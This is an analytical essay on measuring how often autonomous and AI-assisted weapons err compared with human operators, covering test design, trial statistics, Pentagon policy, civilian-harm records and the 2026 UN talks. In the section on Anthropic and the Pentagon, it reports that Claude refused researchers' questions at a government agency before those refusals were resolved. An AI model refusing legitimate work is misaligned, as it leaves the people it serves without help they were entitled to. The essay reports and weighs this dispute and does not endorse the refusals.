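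Simulation can supply many more trials. In a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, the weapon's real computers receive artificial signals in place of radar echoes, and no missile is fired. The 2005 Patriot report said that evaluating a whole battalion required such simulators, to load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". A simulated run can include forty contacts, a jet with a dead transponder and an incoming missile all at once, a combination too dangerous to stage with real pilots.

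The results depend on how well the artificial signals match real ones. If Hawley is right that interference created the false track that led to the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18, a simulator would reproduce that accident only if someone had thought to program the interference. Engineers check their models against live firings, but some checks are missing. Patriot mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile in 2003, and in 2013 DOT&E was still asking the Army to run a flight test against such a missile to validate its simulations.

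Simulated runs also resemble one another. A standard correction for trials that come in groups is:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per group and r is the correlation between runs in the same group. If engineers make 30,000 runs by varying each of 100 scenarios 300 times, and r is 0.1, the runs are worth only about 970 independent trials. A clean record would then show a failure rate below about 1 in 320, a long way from 1 in 10,000.

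Exercises with real aircraft can produce events that nobody programmed. The 2005 report recommended testing Patriot in joint and allied exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors and weapons. The 2013 report repeated the recommendation in almost the same words because the Army had not yet met it. Exercises also rest on assumptions, above all that pilots will keep to safe corridors, and transponders will work, as often as they do in war.

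A software update can make all this evidence outdated. The Patriot software tested in 2012 and 2013 performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others, so a thousand trials of the old version without a failure would have been uncertain evidence about the new one.

### A fair test for the people

Testing the human operators needs as much care as testing the machine. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* (Cowley and colleagues, 2022) recommends designing the test around the differences between human and machine cognition, giving both sides matching trials, and following the normal standards of psychological research. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used to judge general-purpose AI models and found that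 existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure the differences between humans and models reliably. Neither paper is about weapons, but their advice applies easily to military comparisons.

The software and the human crew should start from the same information. In an air-defence test, this means the same recorded radar tracks, IFF replies and messages, including the late and garbled ones. If engineers clean the data for the software, testers should either give the crew an equally clean display or report the cleaning time as part of the software's working time. The clock should start and stop at the same events for both.

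Equal practice is harder to define. A program may train on thousands of labelled images to learn an aircraft's shape, which a person may learn from five. Forcing the same number of examples on both would handicap the program, and the result would be of no use to a commander. It is more sensible to give each side the preparation it would have in service and to publish what that was. Fatigue should also match service, so a test of how well a watch performs in its sixth hour should use operators who have already worked the first five.

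Before the test, the organisers should decide what counts as an error, how to score undecided cases, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Scorers should not know whether a person or a program produced an answer. The organisers should report hits and false alarms separately.

A comparison should also include who the operators were and how much their error rates differed. If 18 operators in a group of 20 make errors 1% of the time and the other two make them 11% of the time, the group average is 2%. A machine with a 1% error rate would beat that average but only match the 18 better operators. Retraining the other two might reduce errors as much as buying the machine.

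Differences between people also reduce the value of repeated trials. If 23 operators make 100 decisions each, and the correlation between decisions by the same person is a modest 0.05, the 2,300 decisions provide only about as much information as 390 independent ones. If 230 operators made ten decisions each, the total would be equivalent to almost 1,600. Armed forces rarely have 230 trained operators to spare, so a shortage of operators may limit a trial before a shortage of scenarios does.

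Few official comparisons include enough detail to check any of this. Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that in exercises in late 2023, AI recommendations "frequently fell short" of humans in proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. This seems to conflict with DASH 3, but without error rates or a description of the humans, nobody can tell whether the software had improved by 2025 or the comparison was easier.

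### Why combat does not supply the missing trials

Wars produce far more decisions than any test range, but armed forces seldom count the times someone correctly held fire, as in the case of the two cruisers. Without that count, it is hard to calculate a failure rate even when the mistakes are known.

Some of the evidence is secret. CENTCOM has acknowledged that its forces killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, in 2023 after mistaking him for an Al Qaeda target, but it says many of the investigation's findings are classified. Outsiders therefore know that a mistake happened, but cannot tell whether to attribute it to a sensor, an analyst or an informant.

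Even the number of victims can remain in dispute. Airwars tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the US-led coalition's actions against Islamic State, while the coalition has admitted 1,437. The estimated death rate per strike would differ almost sixfold depending on which count an analyst used. Neither total separates people whom the coalition mistook for fighters from bystanders near a correctly identified target.

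The military may not know whether AI was used in a particular strike. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Moore said computer vision had helped find the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, whose family later received an American letter of condolence. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

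The second answer greatly weakens the first, because a missing indication means little if nobody recorded when AI was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none examined the technology used to choose the target. The death toll is also unsettled. According to the 2026 investigation, the military admitted one civilian death in the strikes. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* cites an official report that admitted two, without saying whether they were in Iraq or Syria.

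Missing labels make a real difference harder to detect. Suppose there are equal numbers of strikes with and without AI, the true error rates are 2% and 1%, and the records mislabel 20% of each group. The apparent rates would be 1.8% and 1.2%, and telling them apart would take about 6,400 strikes in each group instead of 2,300. If the labels were no better than chance, no number of strikes would be enough.

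Officials have also not disclosed in detail the role of AI in the 2026 strike on the school in Minab. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions that the Pentagon announced an investigation. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on Maven, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery among contributing factors in the Iran campaign. That is more than officials had said before, but it does not establish what the software recommended for any particular target or who checked it.

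### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. It lists human error and problems in how people and machines interact among the causes of failure, along with software faults and enemy interference. A test that followed this reasoning would measure the weapon and its crew together.

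The Department of Defense announced an update to its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023, though ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that its core had not changed. The directive calls for realistic developmental and operational tests, and for evidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but some supervised weapons are exempt, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. The directive does not set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials, or require a comparison with human operators.

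A further revision of the directive was due in early September, but none appears to be public. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Gallego's office published a letter in which he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops.

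The memorandum also required, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national-security AI, though these may stay classified. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", which testers can estimate by counting failures once the conditions are listed. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. No failure rate can fully measure robustness, because testers cannot randomly sample conditions that nobody has foreseen.

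Under a new Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse relevant test data and approvals. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reuse is sensible when trials are scarce, if someone can recognise a material change. Patriot's software updates suggest this can be difficult without another test.

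Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants military AI to pass certification before the government awards a contract, with a public-style summary of its tests, training data and known failures. The summary would show buyers which conditions the developer had tested, but it would not provide the missing trials, most of which can come only from use.

Armed forces could collect those trials after fielding a weapon if they kept records. An October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, looked at 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of the 10 officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles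 to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge of guidance on responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

DOT&E, not that division, oversees operational testing, and it has shrunk too. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. No later staffing figure appears to be public. The law still requires operational tests of major weapons, but DOT&E now has fewer people to judge whether the tests are realistic and to press for changes. Even before the cuts, the office had spent at least eight years asking the Army to test Patriot among large numbers of friendly aircraft.

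## Which human should a weapon be measured against?

Even with enough trials to measure a weapon's error rates precisely, someone would still have to decide which people the weapon should outperform, and on which errors. Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that armed forces may, or even should, use them if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Directive 3000.09 does not set this standard. The argument has several versions, which need different evidence.

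### The case for weapons that err less

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin bases his argument on soldiers' fear and anger. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it cannot take revenge. Arkin also thinks a robot could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the suggested explanation for the altitude error on the Vincennes. He did not claim that existing machines were good enough, and he supported a moratorium on such weapons in the meantime.

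Arkin's argument has two premises: that emotions cause a large share of wrongful killings, and that software can tell fighters from civilians at least as well as soldiers can. He supported the first with a US Army survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by kicking them or damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The survey is good evidence that anger leads to abuse, but it provides little evidence about mistaken identity. The volunteers in the shooting simulator felt little fear and still shot harmless people. The second premise was a prediction in 2010, and the public figures for target recognition since then do not confirm it.

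Emotions can also stop people from killing. The Swaddle's *The World Is Turning to AI Weapons to Reduce War Casualties* retells a story by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, about a six-year-old girl who pretended to herd goats while reporting his unit's position to the Taliban. Scharre says the law allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but none even considered it. A test that scored decisions only by the target's legal status would count their restraint as a miss.

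Robert Work, then vice chairman of a US government commission on AI, made a more modest claim in 2021. He expected AI weapons to misidentify fewer targets, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". His argument needs only a plausible hypothesis and a safe way to test it, so it supports research and trials but not yet use in war. The Swaddle also reports the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's objection that calling a machine "ethical" tricks people into trusting it. This applies better to Arkin's title than to Work's hypothesis, because testers can count misidentified targets without treating the machine as a moral agent.

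The United States made a similar case at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, mentions munitions that deactivate themselves, software that estimates the likely harm to civilians, and automated functions that help weapons strike more accurately. These benefits are plausible, but many arise after a person has chosen the target, and the argument also depends on automation improving that choice.

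Larry Lewis, an analyst who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, offers more direct evidence. His reviews of American operations found that misidentification, in which troops mistake civilians for fighters, causes many civilian casualties, so better identification could prevent many casualties. But the share of casualties caused by misidentification is not an error rate, because it leaves out decisions that harmed no civilians. That share also limits how much a machine could reduce casualties by identifying people better. If misidentification caused half of all civilian deaths, and a machine prevented half of those, the total would fall by a quarter.

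### One machine, several standards

Suppose 1,000 doubtful contacts approach a ship, 100 of them hostile and 900 harmless. The error counts below are invented. The last two columns show the errors weighted, first with a miss counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, then with the reverse.

| | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Total errors | Score if a miss is five times as bad | Score if a false alarm is five times as bad |
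|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average operator | 20 | 54 | 74 | 154 | 290 |
| Well-trained operator | 12 | 36 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| Well-trained operator, rested and with more time | 5 | 9 | 14 | 34 | 50 |
| Existing crew with its equipment | 10 | 18 | 28 | 68 | 100 |
| Machine | 4 | 27 | 31 | 47 | 139 |

The machine has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than either the average or the well-trained operator. It would not meet an absolute limit of 10 misses and 9 false alarms, which only the rested operator meets. Compared with the existing crew, it has six fewer misses and nine more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

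Changing the machine's threshold could also change the result. Under the equal-bell-curve model, a stricter threshold would give this machine about 6 misses and 18 false alarms, which is better than the crew's result under any weighting of the two errors. An even stricter threshold would give just under 10 misses and 9 false alarms, which narrowly meets the absolute limit. A machine that fails at one threshold may therefore pass at another, so testers should compare its results across all thresholds with the human results before rejecting it.

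When a navy is deciding whether to replace a crew with a machine, a good standard would be the crew after cheap improvements such as repairs, data links and training. The existing crew and its equipment are the natural standard because the machine would replace them, but that comparison can favor the machine just because the equipment has been neglected. The Gettysburg's crew, for example, were losing friendly IFF replies. A machine with working sensors could easily have outperformed them, but the obvious remedy was to repair the IFF. The average operator is a weaker standard because a few poor operators can lower the average.

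The rested operator with more time is a fair standard only if someone can provide the time. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it wouldn't make a hurried operator careful, since five seconds per bag was the hurried condition in the luggage experiment.

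An absolute limit prevents a machine from passing just because people do badly. But if the limit applies only to machines, it could keep in place a crew that misses it by more than the machine does. Sometimes there is no operator to compare with. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jammed communications the strongest military case for autonomy, since a drone that has lost contact with its pilot is otherwise useless. The alternative to an autonomous attack is then no attack, or perhaps an artillery barrage. The comparison should use whichever would happen.

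### What an average rate leaves out

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three duties under international humanitarian law: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and to take feasible precautions. The law judges an attack by these duties, not by the attacker's average accuracy. An army truck might be a lawful target on an empty road but an unlawful one outside a crowded school. Software that labels it "army truck" in both places is correct each time, so its recognition score would not show that the second attack was unlawful.

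Supporters can reply that error rates still matter in law. A commander can hardly take feasible precautions without knowing which of two weapons hits more civilians, and soldiers also misjudge context. This argument is strongest for missile defence on the open sea, where there are few civilians and the main difficulty is identification. It is much weaker in a town, where there is no agreed standard for how much harm is disproportionate.

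A second objection is that every copy of a program shares the same faults. If 100 ships have crews that each shoot down a friendly aircraft once a century on average, independently of one another, the fleet has about one such accident a year. The ships might instead all run software with a hidden fault that has a 1% chance of being triggered each year and, when triggered, makes every ship shoot down one friendly aircraft. The average is still one aircraft a year, but most years pass without an accident, and about once a century 100 aircraft are shot down at once.

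Long periods without a mistake would also mislead anyone who checked the software's record. The software has a 90% chance of going ten years without a mistake, while the crews' chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Because all the ships share the software's fault, ten years without a mistake provide only about ten ship-years of evidence, rather than the 1,000 they appear to.

Human errors can have a common cause too, such as the standing instructions of 1988 or the training of Patriot crews before 2003. Software has an advantage here, because engineers can correct every copy, whereas each new crew has to be trained. Navies could reduce the risk further by updating a few ships at a time or by using different programs. But engineers can correct a fault only after someone notices it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that errors can spread faster than people catch them. It adds that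 engineers can trace the decisions of older systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which follow written rules, but not those of software that learns its own rules. It would be harder to show that a fault in such software had been fixed.

A machine with a lower error rate can still cause more errors if it is used more. If troops make 1,000 attacks and 2% hit the wrong target, there are 20 mistakes. If a cheap, fast system halves that rate but leads to 3,000 attacks, there are 30. Halving the error rate reduces the number of mistakes only if the number of attacks less than doubles. Most of the additional civilian deaths in Somalia after 2017 likewise came from an increase in strikes.

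One reply is that extra attacks may shorten a war or replace more destructive ones, so the fair measure would be civilian deaths per military objective achieved. This measure is reasonable in principle, but using it requires knowing how the war would have gone without the extra attacks. Extra attacks are less of a concern in missile defence, where the enemy decides how many missiles arrive, although more sensors and launchers can still produce more false tracks to fire at.

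Accuracy doesn't settle who is responsible. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, and the UN human rights office has raised concerns about accountability, according to Anews. Supporters answer that the commander who chose to use the weapon in that place remains responsible. They can also point out that human decisions don't guarantee accountability, since nobody was disciplined for the Vincennes shootdown. If a machine halved civilian deaths, rejecting it to keep a person accountable would mean accepting deaths it could have prevented. People who think a human must answer for every killing may accept that, however low the machine's error rate.

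### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement by describing his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost province and had been in a firefight for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction", he writes. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

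On its face, this supports the other side, because an elite soldier with good support made the kind of error that a machine might avoid. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by combining sensor data and pointing out contradictions. He objects to letting it make the final decision in close ground combat, where a child by the road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He thinks judging intent there requires an understanding that more data and computing power cannot supply.

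His story shows that human judgement can fail, but it doesn't test that claim because it contains no machine for comparison. It also shows why "a well-trained operator" is too vague a standard, since Ramos was highly trained but had been fighting for twenty hours. The reports may not have been independent, because the intercepts could have led the snipers and gunners to expect enemies. If every input agreed, software given the same inputs would have had no contradiction to point out. A separate source, such as a reliable display of where the other Rangers were, would have been more useful.

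Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in controlled airspace, where he says telling objects apart is straightforward. But the Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns all happened in the air. The sky has fewer objects than a street, but a radar track with no IFF reply can be as hard to identify as a figure in a window.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

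A dispute in 2026 concerned a similar question about language models. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that February that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

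Amodei also said that these weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement of highly trained professional troops. That implies a high human standard, but his statement included no error rates for the weapons or the troops. His claim is plausible given how little public testing exists, but the lack of testing also prevents outsiders from checking it.

On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from the department's contracts. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, defended the decision on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That restriction is much broader than the two exclusions in MeriTalk's account. The department had nevertheless used Claude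 to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's argument about reliability in court was that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. On 25 September a federal appeals court found the concern reasonable and upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one, although a lower court had struck down a parallel designation in August.

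Anthropic was worried about false alarms, in which a weapon attacks the wrong people, and the Pentagon about misses, in which a system refuses a legitimate order. Both worries could be justified, and a tendency to refuse could, like any other fault, appear in every unit that used the model. The court decided only that the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, which is much easier to establish than how often Claude would refuse. Excluding Anthropic also does not answer its claim about autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon would still have to show that another company's model was reliable enough.

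The case was still open in late November. The government had asked the full appeals court not to rehear it, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely.

### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks have not settled on a standard either. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its five-yearly review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years developing rules on autonomous weapons. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties to the treaty have to agree, so they compromised and left open whether any rules will be binding.

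Countries at UN talks agreed to "develop" an international pact on autonomous weapons after some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts will draft the pact and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

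The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under this absolute standard, a weapon that targeted people would be illegal even if it made half as many mistakes as soldiers. If Arkin's prediction proved right, some civilians would die under such a ban who would otherwise have lived, but if it proved wrong, the ban would save people whom a more permissive rule would have put at risk while armed forces tested the prediction.

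The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the next two years would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. States could instead permit any weapon that errs less than soldiers do, but they would have to agree on which soldiers to compare it with and how many misses are as bad as one false alarm. They would also have to disclose test results for both the weapons and the soldiers, which armed forces seldom publish.
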